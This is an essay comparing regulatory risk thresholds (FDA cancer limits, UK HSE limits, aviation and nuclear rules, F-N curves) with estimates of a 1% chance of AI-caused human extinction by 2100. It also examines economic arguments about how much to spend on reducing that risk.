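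The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set its 1986 safety goals by comparison with everyday dangers. A nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of dying of cancer that people within ten miles already face from other causes. Sadowitz and Graham report the commission's own conversion of this limit as about two in a million a year, or 1.4 in 10,000 over a lifetime. A parallel goal limits the risk that people near a plant will die soon after an accident there to 0.1% of their risk of dying in all other accidents.

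Britain's "one in a million" is a yearly risk, while the American cancer threshold is a lifetime risk. A yearly risk of one in a million adds up to about one in 14,000 over 70 years. The table converts several limits to the same basis.

| Limit | As written | Over a 70-year life, or a 40-year career for workers |
|---|---|---|
| FDA, drug residues in meat | 1 in a million per lifetime | 1 in a million |
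| EPA, Superfund sites | 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 per lifetime | 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 |
| UK, "broadly acceptable" for the public | 1 in a million a year | About 1 in 14,000 |
| US nuclear safety goal, cancer deaths near a plant | 2 in a million a year | About 1 in 7,000 |
| UK, "unacceptable" for the public | 1 in 10,000 a year | About 1 in 140 |
| UK, "unacceptable" for workers | 1 in 1,000 a year | About 1 in 25 |
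| US, maximum radiation dose for nuclear workers | 1 in 400 a year | About 1 in 10 |

The figures in the bottom rows are high, but they are upper limits, and people at well-run sites are normally far below them. The EPA tends to set a very strict limit and then grant exceptions, while the NRC sets a looser one and requires plants to do better wherever they practically can. In a 1993 statement issued with the EPA, the NRC said the two approaches had largely the same practical effect.

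The NRC also tried to create an explicit de minimis category. In 1990 it proposed to treat some small radiation doses as "below regulatory concern". For old nuclear sites, this meant a dose that carried a cancer risk of about five in a million a year, or 3.5 in 10,000 over a lifetime. The public objected, and the commission never adopted the policy. Many people evidently did not want officials to dismiss a risk that size, even though the NRC's ordinary limits already permitted larger ones.

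### Why aviation accepts one percent for a pilot

Aircraft designers must keep the probability of any catastrophic system failure much lower, at no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. A catastrophic failure normally means losing the aircraft and most of the people on board.

Aviation regulators worked out their limit from accident records. Large aircraft used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of these came from failures in the aircraft's systems. That gave a target of one system-caused disaster in ten million hours. The regulators then assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could cause such a disaster, and divided the target equally among them, which allowed each one in a billion flight hours.

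The limit of one in a billion per hour applies to each type of failure separately. If all 100 types were exactly at the limit, a passenger who spent 1,000 hours in the air over her lifetime would have a one-in-10,000 chance of dying from one of them. That is not far from the lifetime figures for people who live near nuclear plants.

The same industry lets a pilot fly with up to a 1% chance of a heart attack, a seizure or some other sudden incapacitation each year. European aviation cardiologists developed this "1% rule" in the 1980s and 1990s, and on its face it looks wildly inconsistent with one in a billion. The calculation behind it ends at the same place, though:

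1. A year has 8,760 hours, so 1% a year is about one in a million per hour.
2. A pilot who collapses mostly endangers the flight around take-off and landing, which make up about 10% of the flying time. This brings the risk down to about one in ten million per hour.
3. The second pilot would fail to take control about one time in a hundred, so the risk of a crash is about one in a billion per hour.

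The authorities accept a 1% chance that a pilot collapses because another trained pilot is sitting next to him. Nobody who defends the rule is accepting a 1% chance that the aircraft crashes. The calculation would not justify the rule for a pilot flying passengers alone, because he would have no backup. Some of its assumptions are debatable. Some specialists argue that 2% would be reasonable now, and some national authorities use no numerical limit.

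### Risks of about one percent that fall on individuals

Governments know that some people face about a 1% chance of death. An American nuclear worker who received the maximum permitted dose would reach an added cancer risk of 1% after about four years. For radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground into houses, the EPA has recommended that householders act when the lifetime cancer risk reaches about one in 100. That is 10,000 times the risk level the FDA uses for residues in meat.

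About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, out of a population of about 340 million. If that rate continues, the chance of dying in a crash over a 78-year life is roughly 0.9%.

Regulators do not ignore risks of this size. Governments require seat belts, airbags, crash tests and driving licences, and they set speed limits. People tolerate the risk of road deaths for the benefit of getting around, but they also spend a lot of money to reduce it. Radon differs in another way, because it comes from the ground and no company is imposing the risk. It mostly endangers the people who own or live in the house, and the EPA's level is advice to them.

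Research cited by Shrader-Frechette (2024) in *Finkel, Johnson, and empirical elicitations of risk magnitudes* suggests that, for the same benefit, the public demands that a risk imposed on it be about a thousand times smaller than one it chooses. A scale of cancer risks in *Air Pollution in Kazakhstan and Its Health Risk Assessment* treats a lifetime risk between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 as acceptable for workers exposed on the job, but not for the general population. Workers are supposed to know about the dangers of the job and be paid for taking them, and employers can train them and monitor their health. But some workers may not choose dangerous jobs freely, and labour groups have had good reason to press for lower limits.

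### Is one in a million arbitrary?

Kelly, a toxicology consultant, tried in 1991 to learn why so many agencies used one in a million. She and her colleagues contacted the White House, the EPA, the FDA, two former heads of the EPA, Greenpeace and many others, and no agency could give her a source. One person said the figure came from the odds of a lightning strike. Another had assumed somebody liked the sound of the phrase. She concluded that the number had no scientific basis, and that regulators had borrowed it from a rule about animal drugs without asking whether it suited other problems.

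She also complained that many officials had come to treat one in a million as the highest risk they could allow, though the FDA had chosen it as the level below which it needn't look any further. She compared the FDA's use of the level to a rule that counts a car moving at one mile per hour as standing still. That rule is sensible, but one mile per hour would be a ridiculous speed limit on a motorway. She argued that meeting the level at hazardous waste sites had cost billions of dollars, for benefits that rarely justified the money.

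John Graham, who co-wrote the 1995 survey, made a similar point about a bill that Congress considered around 1990. He said it would have shut down any factory that caused an extra cancer risk of one in a million. Yet a baby born in the United States had about a four-in-a-million chance of being killed by a falling aeroplane, according to *It's a question of balance* (Ochert, 2000). The comparison works well, but Graham may have made the bill sound harsher than it was. A 1990 article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes clean-air bills that would have required factories to reach one in a million eventually. The Senate's version would have let factories that couldn't meet that limit keep running at one in 10,000.

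*Perils of Prudence* raises another objection, arguing that cautious estimates lead agencies to regulate some small risks too strictly while tolerating more serious ones. Suppose chemical A's true cancer risk is almost zero, but its upper bound is ten in a million because the data are poor and the assessors have allowed for a lot of error. Chemical B has been studied thoroughly, and its upper bound of five in a million is close to its true risk. An agency that could afford to regulate only one would choose A, and more people would get cancer than if it had chosen B.

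Kelly is right about the origin of the number, but her objection is weaker than it sounds. Science can estimate how large a risk is but can't determine how much risk people ought to accept, so a threshold of one in 10,000 has no scientific basis either. Kelly herself says that the people exposed, or their health officials, should judge what is acceptable.

Mantel and Bryan gave a good reason to set a numerical threshold. They warned that strictly demanding absolute safety could lead people to accept high risks. Since nobody can prove absolute safety, officials would settle for the best available substitute, such as a test in which 100 animals stayed healthy, and a substance with a 4.5% risk can pass that test. A threshold, even an openly arbitrary one, at least requires people to calculate the risk.

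The one-in-a-million level is also easier to defend in the setting where the FDA adopted it. About 200 million Americans ate meat, so a one-in-a-million risk to each meant at most 200 cancers over their lifetimes, or about three a year. At one in 10,000, the total would be 20,000. Some EPA offices later applied the one-in-a-million limit to a hypothetical person with the greatest possible exposure at a single site. If only a few people live near the site, the limit may prevent far less than one case of cancer, and Kelly's complaint about cost is much stronger.

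Some evidence suggests ordinary people would pick a similar number. In 2023 Adam Finkel and Branden Johnson published a survey asking members of the public which risks of death they considered effectively zero. Shrader-Frechette, a philosopher of science, says the answers support one in a million as a de minimis level. She also cautions that 30% of respondents got none of four elementary probability questions right, and only 27% got three or four right. People who can't work with probabilities may not mean the small numbers they write down, which was also a problem with the public's estimates of extinction risk.

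Her other main objection is that small risks add up. The survey asked about one exposure at a time, though it mentioned that many small risks could accumulate. Shrader-Frechette cites an estimate that the median American's body contains 1,800 toxic chemicals. Not all of them do harm at the levels found, but if each carried a one-in-a-million risk and the risks simply added together, the total would be 1.8 in a thousand. That is above the level OSHA treats as significant, even though each chemical's risk would count as de minimis on its own.

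## Can a cancer threshold be compared with an extinction risk?

One percent is 10,000 times the one-in-a-million cancer threshold, but that ratio is only useful if the two figures measure similar things, and they differ in four ways. The threshold applies to one person at a time, while extinction kills everyone at once. Regulators compare the threshold with an upper bound on the risk, while a forecaster who says 1% is usually giving a best guess. The threshold covers a 70-year lifetime, and the extinction estimate covers the rest of the century. The threshold also applies to a single substance, such as one drug residue in beef, while the estimate covers a whole technology and everything people might do with it.

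Even if the measures matched, one in a million is only the level at which the FDA starts to examine a risk. Regulators would clearly examine a risk 10,000 times that size, but to know whether they would allow it, we need the limits they use when they ban things.

### One person or everyone

Suppose a chemical reaches all 8.3 billion people and gives each of them a one-in-a-million chance of dying of cancer. If each person's risk is independent of everyone else's, the number of deaths will almost certainly be close to 8,300. The chance that the chemical kills everyone is one in a million multiplied by itself 8.3 billion times, which has about 50 billion zeros after the decimal point. If the risk of extinction is 1%, the most likely outcome is that nobody dies, but there is a one-in-a-hundred chance that everyone does.

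A limit on individual risk therefore misses something important about extinction, but it still applies, because extinction would kill each person too. If humanity has a 1% chance of dying out by 2100, a child who would otherwise live until then has a 1% chance of dying that way. If the risk is the same every year, someone with 40 years left to live faces about 0.5%, and someone with 15 years left faces about 0.2%, which is still 2,000 times one in a million. A person who wouldn't accept that chance of death from a chemical has no obvious reason to accept it from AI just because everyone else would die too.

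### The same risks in yearly terms

If the yearly chance of an event is p, and it stays the same, the chance that the event happens within n years is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A 1% total risk over the 74 years from 2026 to 2100 is equivalent to a constant yearly risk of about 1.4 in 10,000. The cancer threshold, one in a million over 70 years, is equivalent to about 1.4 in 100 million per year. The ratio between the yearly risks is about 9,500, close to the original 10,000 because the two periods are nearly the same length. Converting to yearly risk matters much more when the deadline is short. A 10% chance of extinction within a decade, the lower end of what Evan Hubinger has given, is 100,000 times one in a million, but its yearly risk is about 730,000 times that of the cancer threshold.

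Whether a risk is stated per year or per century also affects how large it sounds. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change, found no compelling reason to value the welfare of future people much below our own, except that they might never exist. It therefore discounted the future by 0.1% a year to allow for extinction. That rate looks small but compounds to about a 9.5% chance of extinction over a century. It was an assumption in an economic model and covered every cause of extinction, so it isn't evidence about AI. But it is about seven times the yearly rate implied by "one percent by 2100".

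| Risk | Per year | Per decade | Per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA cancer threshold | 1 in 70 million | 1 in 7 million | 1 in 700,000 |
| UK "unacceptable" limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Extinction estimate of 1% by 2100 | 1 in 7,400 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 74 |
| Stern Review's allowance for extinction | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 10 |

Britain's "unacceptable" limit for people who live near an industrial site, such as a factory or a nuclear plant, works out at a 1% risk of death per century. A 1% chance of human extinction by 2100 is slightly more than Britain normally allows, and it falls on everyone in the world. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, recall that Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped to found modern risk analysis, proposed the same upper limit for nuclear power. He chose it because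 it roughly matched the risks that people accept in everyday life.

This comparison is more informative than the ratio of 10,000 because it uses a limit on what regulators allow. Its result is also much less clear-cut. The superforecasters' 0.38% for AI-caused extinction by 2100 comes to about one in 19,000 a year, which is within the tolerable range under the British rules. To be "broadly acceptable", the chance of extinction by 2100 would have to be below about 0.007%.

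### Best guesses and upper bounds

Cancer assessors overestimate risk on purpose, so it might seem unfair to compare a best guess of the extinction risk from AI with a threshold that regulators apply to those overestimates.

Comparing a best guess of AI risk with the cancer threshold is too lenient, because an agency that treated AI like a food additive would use a figure near the top of the plausible range. The 95th percentile of the pooled forecasts from the 2022 tournament was 37%, which is 370,000 times the cancer threshold.

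About one forecaster in twenty put the risk at 37% or higher, but that doesn't make 37% a proper upper bound. Polling more forecasters doesn't narrow the range of plausible risks the way testing more mice does. Some people who say "one percent" may also mean it as an upper bound, and their figure can already be compared directly with one in a million.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, describe the same choice for tests of AI models. A developer measuring how much a model helps people with a dangerous task can check whether the average improvement stays below the limit, or whether the upper end of the confidence interval does. The second test is close to what toxicologists do. If the interval overlaps the limit, Raman and colleagues want the developer to test a larger sample.

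In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff looked for past events that might suggest how often something like artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI at least as capable as people across most tasks, goes catastrophically wrong. One group, product defects, included recalled cars, withdrawn drugs and the US standard for acceptable cancer risk. That standard is weak evidence of how often disasters happen, because it shows how much risk officials permit. Freitas-Groff also notes that product defects probably differ a lot from an AI with the wrong goals. Across all his groups, the implied chance of AGI-caused extinction by 2070 ranged from one in 10,000, which is 100 times one in a million, to one in six.

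### One substance or a whole technology

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that a limit should be stricter when it covers fewer of the ways something can go wrong. American rocket launches once had a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: flying debris, toxic gas and the blast. The regulator replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which left the total about the same. By this reasoning, a limit for all of AI should be looser than a limit for one chemical.

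A cancer threshold of one in a million would have to be 10,000 times looser to allow a 1% risk. Separate risks from chemicals could plausibly add up to that much, since people live with thousands of chemicals and no agency limits their combined risk. But officials can ban a chemical that turns out to be worse than expected and leave the others on sale, while nobody would be left to correct a mistake that caused extinction. Even if ten AI companies each contributed a tenth of a 1% extinction risk, each company's share would be 1,000 times the cancer threshold.

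Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute make the more radical objection that safety only means something for a particular system in a particular setting. Aviation regulators certify a specific aircraft design for the conditions it will fly in, and they have no test for vehicles in general. On this view, safety engineering has no counterpart to a single figure for the risk from "AI".

This is a good argument about AI in a hospital or a weapons system. It's less convincing about a very capable system that does things nobody deployed it to do, because there is no intended setting to test it in. Koessler and colleagues consider a similar objection, that AI is like electricity and has countless uses whose effects no developer can foresee. They reply that regulators should specify which effects count. They think a limit on the developer makes most sense where a single event could do large-scale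 harm and there is no business further down the chain to hold responsible.

### Limits on disasters that kill many people

Two events can be equally likely and do very different amounts of harm. According to Open University course material, a radiation release from a British nuclear power station that kills 100 people is about as likely as dying on a ten-mile bicycle ride. The expected deaths from the release are about 100 times as high.

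Some regulators use an *F-N curve* to judge whether accidents are too frequent for their size. It plots F, how often accidents kill N or more people, against N, the number of deaths. Each step along either axis is a tenfold increase. The regulator draws a downward-sloping line and treats accidents above it as too frequent. If the slope is −1, an accident that kills ten times as many people may happen a tenth as often. If the slope is −2, it may happen only a hundredth as often, which puts extra weight on the largest disasters.

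Countries differ widely on how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. British officials set the threshold for unacceptable risk at one in 10,000 a year for the transport of dangerous substances, while Swiss officials set it at one in a billion for tunnels and fixed installations.

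Extinction today would kill 8.3 billion people, 8.3 million times as many as 1,000. With a slope of −1, we divide the limit for 1,000 deaths by 8.3 million to get the limit for extinction. With a slope of −2, which the Dutch nuclear regulator uses, we divide by 8.3 million twice.

| Limit | For 1,000 deaths | Slope | Extended to 8.3 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, transport of dangerous substances | 1 in 10,000 a year | −1 (assumed) | 1 in 83 billion a year |
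| Switzerland, tunnels and fixed installations | 1 in 1 billion a year | −1 (assumed) | 1 in 8.3 quadrillion a year |
| Netherlands, nuclear | 1 in 1 billion a year | −2 | 1 in 69 sextillion a year |

Even on the British line, a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 would be about 11 million times too high.

These extended limits are hard to take literally. The Dutch one allows extinction once in a period about five trillion times the age of the universe. Regulators drew the lines with tankers, tunnels and reactors in mind, and nothing suggests they meant them to extend this far. Nobody could show that a technology met such a limit, because the chance of a mistake in the safety argument would be far larger than the limit. A government that enforced it would have to forbid anything with even a far-fetched route to extinction.

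The world already exceeds the limit without AI. Freitas-Groff's weighted average for the risk of extinction from asteroids, exploding stars, biological attacks and similar threats is roughly one in a million a year, about 90,000 times the extended British figure. This isn't a very strong objection to applying the limit to AI, because regulators limit the risk that an operator adds. The FDA, for example, limits the cancer risk from drug residues even though people's risk of cancer from other causes is far higher.

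These are all reasons to doubt how much stricter the limit should be for 8.3 billion deaths than for 1,000, but none of them suggests that it should be looser. An F-N curve counts accidents that kill N *or more* people, so the limits for 1,000 deaths already cover extinction. A 1% chance of extinction by 2100, or 1.4 in 10,000 a year, exceeds the British limit even without counting smaller disasters, and exceeds the Swiss limit by a factor of more than 100,000. A limit set by extending the line would also account only for deaths. Extinction would end any chance of recovery too, which is a reason for a stricter limit than the number of deaths alone would give.

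The strongest case for leniency is that these limits apply to one site or one kind of transport. A country with 100 sites at the British limit would face a 1% yearly chance of a disaster with 1,000 deaths, so people may already live with more of this risk than the limits suggest. Burnup and Smith, two British risk consultants, also note that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, sets clear boundaries for individual risk but gives only guidance on societal risk. According to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which concerns sites where a major accident could happen, its policy was not to force operators to reduce a purely societal risk. It wanted them to make cheap improvements voluntarily and to achieve more as old plant wore out. But extinction isn't a purely societal risk, since a 1% chance by 2100 also exceeds Britain's limit for individuals.

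### What people have proposed for AI

In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI* (2025), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compares the risk of extinction with the risk of a nuclear meltdown. If an acceptable chance of a meltdown is one in 10 million a year, he says, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes that today's AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

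Multiplying Russell's limits by those factors shows that he is assuming a current risk of about one in 1,000 a year, the same rate as the Stern Review's. For someone who puts the risk at 1% by 2100, it would be 14,000 to 140,000 times too high. The looser end of his range is almost the same as the FDA's cancer threshold of 1.4 in 100 million a year, so he is in effect asking that AI add no more to each person's yearly risk of death than a negligible residue in meat does.

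Russell's limit is lenient by the standards of an F-N curve. He wants extinction to be 10 to 100 times rarer than a meltdown, but if a meltdown killed 100,000 people, a curve with a slope of −1 would require extinction to be 83,000 times rarer. In NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*, he also asks governments to set a separate acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence, which is roughly what an F-N curve does.

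Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, compares the risk from AI with the risk of flying. There are about 100,000 commercial flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or about one accident in 10 million flights. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) calls this rate "a very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. It's an upper bound because a plane crash kills hundreds of people at most, far fewer than extinction would.

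Price doesn't say what counts as a flight. If it means building superhuman AI once, a 1% chance of extinction is 100,000 times too high. If every new model counts as a flight, and companies release 100 of them, the total allowance rises to one in 100,000, and 1% is still 1,000 times too high. A forecaster whose estimate is near one in a million would be over the limit on the first reading but under it on the second.

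One objection Price considers is that engineers can calculate the risk of a mechanical failure, while nobody can do that for AI. He answers with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers claimed to be aiming for a one-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but the physicist Richard Feynman found that its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. The engineers had no large statistical trials either, and Price says that probabilities in risk management are often rough and disputed. But he concedes that the engineers who warned about the launch had designed the part that failed, while AI researchers who warn about AGI are talking about something that doesn't exist yet. That difference is large, even if it is one of degree, as he says.

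The other objection is "Pascal's mugging", the problem that someone can demand almost anything by claiming a tiny chance of an enormous disaster. If tiny probabilities matter, Price's rule would seem to forbid nearly everything. Price replies that we have to rely on the expertise of whoever raises the alarm, and that the claimed probabilities for AI are far from tiny. This reply works for an estimate of 1% or 10%, but it doesn't fully justify a limit of one in 10 million. Anyone who enforced that limit would have to take seriously a claimed risk of one in a million, and it's very hard to tell a sound claim of that size from an invented one.

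Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI safety, wants companies to calculate the risk of superintelligence before they build it. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* quotes his definition of the "Compton constant" as "the probability that we will lose control" over superintelligence. He named the constant after Arthur Compton, a physicist who considered the chance of a catastrophe before the first nuclear test in 1945. Tegmark thinks that if several companies agreed on a method, the results would create political pressure for safety measures. According to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), he calculated a 90% chance that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat.

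The Compton constant is an estimate of risk, so a government would still need to choose a limit for it. If the estimate is 90%, the choice hardly matters, because no one has proposed a limit anywhere near that high. The choice would matter a lot if the companies' estimates were 0.1%. The constant also measures the chance of losing control of AI, which is a broader event than extinction.

Raman and colleagues, at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, mostly propose limits on what a model can do. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model exceeds the limit if it is substantially more useful to an attacker than internet archives, scientific papers and technical manuals. Because nobody can estimate the risks well, they want wide safety margins. To prevent an AI from copying itself, for example, they would set the limit several levels before that point. They don't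 give definite likelihoods. One of their sample limits concerns AI that speeds up AI research by "y%", with a "z%" increase in the likelihood of losing control, and they leave both values for others to set.

They also cite a survey of AI experts in which between 51% and 78% agreed that third parties should set such limits. Almost 97% thought it was technically feasible to halt development or deployment immediately when a model crosses a limit.

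Khlaaf and Myers West are particularly worried about companies setting their own limits. Starr thinks technical experts in a democracy should estimate the risks and let others decide which to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies now do both, and that they use talk of an arms race with China and "speculative" existential risks to justify weaker standards for military AI. They criticise companies for promising that a model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without saying what that means or how likely it may be. Ordinary safety engineering requires a number. Under a standard grading system for protective equipment, such as emergency shut-offs, equipment in the best grade can fail in at most 0.01% of the cases where someone needs it. Equipment that fails in 1% of those cases is on the border between the two lowest of the four grades.

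They and Russell disagree about whether extinction is a serious possibility, but they agree that elected governments should decide how much risk is acceptable. A government could set a limit without settling the disagreement, because the British limit on an individual's risk of death is the same whatever the cause.

Koessler and colleagues also think regulators have the best claim to set the limits, but they don't propose a number for AI. They think risk estimates are too unreliable for a strict rule and that companies would be tempted to produce low ones. They suggest that a company start with a limit on a harm such as deaths from biological attacks, work out which model abilities would push the risk over that limit, and test for those abilities to decide when the model needs more safeguards. Testing for abilities is much easier than estimating the risk. They also warn against letting each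 company measure its added risk against what its rivals are about to release, because every company could then justify recklessness by pointing to the others.

Koessler and colleagues describe three ways to choose the limit. Regulators can look at the risks people already accept, copy another industry, or weigh costs against benefits. Most seem to copy, which may be why so many of them use a limit of one in a million a year for individuals. Koessler and colleagues suspect that copying won't work for AI, because there may be no other industry with comparable benefits, and they think a looser limit can be right when the benefits are larger. Raman and colleagues disagree, at least about the worst outcomes. They call intolerable risks "absolute" and think no benefit could justify failing to make every reasonable effort to avoid them.

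## What does a one-percent risk cost, and could AI's benefits outweigh it?

With 8.3 billion people alive, a 1% chance of human extinction amounts to 83 million expected deaths. About that many people die from all causes every 16 months, at the current rate of about 170,000 a day.

The figure of 83 million deaths is an average, though, and the danger would actually kill either nobody or everyone. An insurer can plan around averages because it covers thousands of houses and some burn down every year, but there is only one human species to insure.

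A 1% chance that everyone dies is as dangerous to any one person as the certain death of one randomly chosen person in a hundred. Most people still think the first is worse, because in the second case 99% of humanity carries on, and the expected number of deaths doesn't reflect that.

### What avoiding the risk is worth in money

Governments put a price on risk with the *value of a statistical life*, the money a population will pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one death on average. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US agencies use a figure of about $10 million, which isn't a price at which anyone would agree to die.

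In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Stanford economist Charles Jones values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 a person. That is more than a year of US GDP per person, which is about $85,000. For 340 million Americans, the total is $34 trillion.

The $100,000 is the value of protecting the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years, so she wouldn't have to pay it all at once. Jones says that paying 5–10% of income a year could be appropriate if the danger is 10 to 20 years away.

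The $10 million figure comes from people's choices about very small risks, so extending it to a 1% risk is a problem. A 1% risk is 1,000 times as large as a one-in-100,000 risk, and someone who would happily pay $100 to avoid the smaller risk may be unable to pay 1,000 times as much. The amount people would pay to avoid a 1% risk is therefore probably below $100,000. Jones's full model accounts for this by assuming that each additional dollar people give up reduces their well-being more than the last.

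Jones also uses COVID-19 as a rough check. The disease killed about 0.3% of those at risk, and the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back activity to avoid it. A 1% risk is about three times as large, so the same rate would justify giving up about 13% of one year's GDP. Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount. Before the final death rate was known, he and two colleagues had estimated that avoiding a pandemic with a 0.44% death rate would be worth 28% of GDP. The comparison favors spending on AI risk in one way, since people gave up income for COVID when the deaths were already happening.

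### Whether the spending works

People should spend no more on reducing a risk than they would pay to remove it, but the right amount also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. If no spending would make AI safer, we should spend nothing, however large the risk.

Jones models this with three numbers. The first is the risk with no spending, which he sets at 1%. The second is the share of it that money could ever remove, which he sets at half. The third is how much of that removable half would go if the country spent a whole year's GDP on it, and he sets this at half too. If X is total spending, measured in years of GDP, the remaining risk is

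risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × (1/2)^X

Spending one year's GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and spending two years' GDP would lower it to 0.625%. With these numbers, Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would cut the risk to 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5% instead, the best policy is to spend 8.3% of GDP a year.

These results don't fit the values he starts from. Cutting the risk from 1% to 0.67% is worth about $33,000 a person at $10 million a life, but spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 a person. Jones says that removing all of the removable risk would be worth 60% of one year's GDP, but in the model people spend 158% of a year's GDP to remove two-thirds of it. The equations in the March 2025 draft appear to count the effect of ten years' spending but the cost of only one. If we count the cost of all ten years,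 each dollar buys about 40 cents' worth of safety at best, and the right amount to spend on these assumptions is zero.

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. The average answer was 8.1% of GDP a year, and a third of the runs gave zero, because the risk was very low or the spending did very little. These runs use the same equations, so the 8.1% is probably much too high and many more of the runs should have given zero.

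Jones's more modest claim, that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile in most cases, may still be right. In a simpler calculation, spending 1% of GDP for ten years costs about $8,500 a person. At $10 million a life, that is worthwhile if it cuts a 1% risk by at least 0.085 percentage points, to roughly 0.9%. On his assumptions about effectiveness, it would cut the risk only to about 0.97%.

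Nobody has measured how well such spending works, and his assumption is a guess. It seems quite pessimistic about the first few billion dollars, which could pay for basic tests and research that nobody has done. The calculation also counts only American lives, about 4% of the people the spending would protect. If we value everyone equally, spending that makes little sense for Americans alone could easily be worth it.

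One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school. Jones told him that the right amount to spend is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". He said AI companies won't spend it unprompted because each one reasons that the danger will come even if it slows down, and that it may be safer than its rivals, so it keeps racing. He suggests that a tax on the chips that train AI could pay for safety research.

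### Counting people who don't exist yet

All these calculations leave out people who would have been born later. In Jones's model, adding one future generation the size of today's population triples the value at stake and raises optimal spending on reducing the risk from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. If we correct the model to count the cost of all ten years of spending, adding that generation raises the optimal amount from zero to between 2% and 3% of GDP a year.

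Other writers also count future generations. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that 10 million billion people could still live on Earth, even on conservative assumptions. A one-percent risk of extinction would then mean an expected loss of 100 trillion lives, more than a million times the 83 million. Toby Ord makes a similar case in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, arguing that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and could have a very long future if it survives.

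The philosopher David Thorstad has challenged the assumption that the danger will pass. Suppose instead that every century is equally good and carries the same risk of extinction. Removing this century's risk completely would then add only as much value as one extra century, whether the risk per century is 1% or 20%, because our descendants would still face the same risk in the next century. Ord's enormous stakes depend on the risk falling to a very low level soon and staying there. That could happen if people learn to control advanced AI, but it's a prediction about the distant future, and we have little evidence for it.

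There is also a practical objection. If trillions of future lives count in full, the argument justifies reducing the risk even at extreme sacrifice to people alive today. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that democratic governments can't adopt such a policy and don't need to, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that they should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is sympathetic to counting future people, but in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) he calls it "an impractical detour" in the case for action on AI, since the people now alive are reason enough.

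### Can we ignore small probabilities?

Multiplying a probability by a number of deaths can lead to absurd conclusions when the probability is tiny and the number is enormous. This is the problem behind "Pascal's mugging", the objection that Huw Price considered when he compared AI with flying. Häggström notes that whenever he crosses a street, he might start a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war. He guesses that the chance is greater than one in 10^30. Some of Bostrom's estimates assume that humanity settles other galaxies, and on those even a one in 10^30 chance of extinction means trillions of expected deaths, but that is no reason for anyone to stay at home.

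One remedy is to treat any probability below some cut-off as zero. The Comte de Buffon, an eighteenth-century French naturalist, proposed one in 10,000, reasoning that a healthy man of 56 has about that chance of dying within the next day and doesn't worry about it. The philosopher Bradley Monton defended the same kind of rule in 2019, with a cut-off of about one in two quadrillion.

Björn Lundgren and Orri Stefánsson argued against all such rules in 2020. Suppose a machine will kill one person out of a million, chosen at random. Each person's risk is one in a million, which is below Buffon's cut-off, so if we apply the rule to each person separately, we ignore all million risks even though someone is certain to die. We could avoid this by considering the group's combined risk, but then we have to decide which risks to combine, and ordinary people can't add up every risk connected with everything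 they do.

The 1% estimate runs into the same difficulty. As a total up to 2100, it is 100 times Buffon's cut-off. Spread evenly, it is one in 7,400 a year, which is still above the cut-off, but only one in 2.7 million a day, so under Buffon's rule we would ignore it every day until 2100. The sensible choice is to look at the whole risk that a decision creates, which is 1% if the decision is whether to build a technology. The superforecasters' 0.38% is also well above the cut-off. An estimate of one in a million for the total risk is below Buffon's cut-off but about two billion times Monton's.

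The Pascal objection doesn't work against a 1% risk. People deal with risks of about 1% all the time, and the case for wearing seat belts rests on the same kind of calculation. The objection has more force against particular attempts to reduce the risk, such as a research project that might have a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction. Bostrom once wrote that cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. Häggström has said that he would be very uneasy if politicians took this literally.

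Ten thousand projects that each cut the risk by one in a million would together cut it by a full percentage point, yet a government with a cut-off for small probabilities would fund none of them. Whether the one-in-a-million estimate has any basis matters more. Häggström thinks the 8,000 expected deaths from a one-in-a-million chance of extinction deserve very serious weight, but he won't call such a risk forbidden on that calculation alone.

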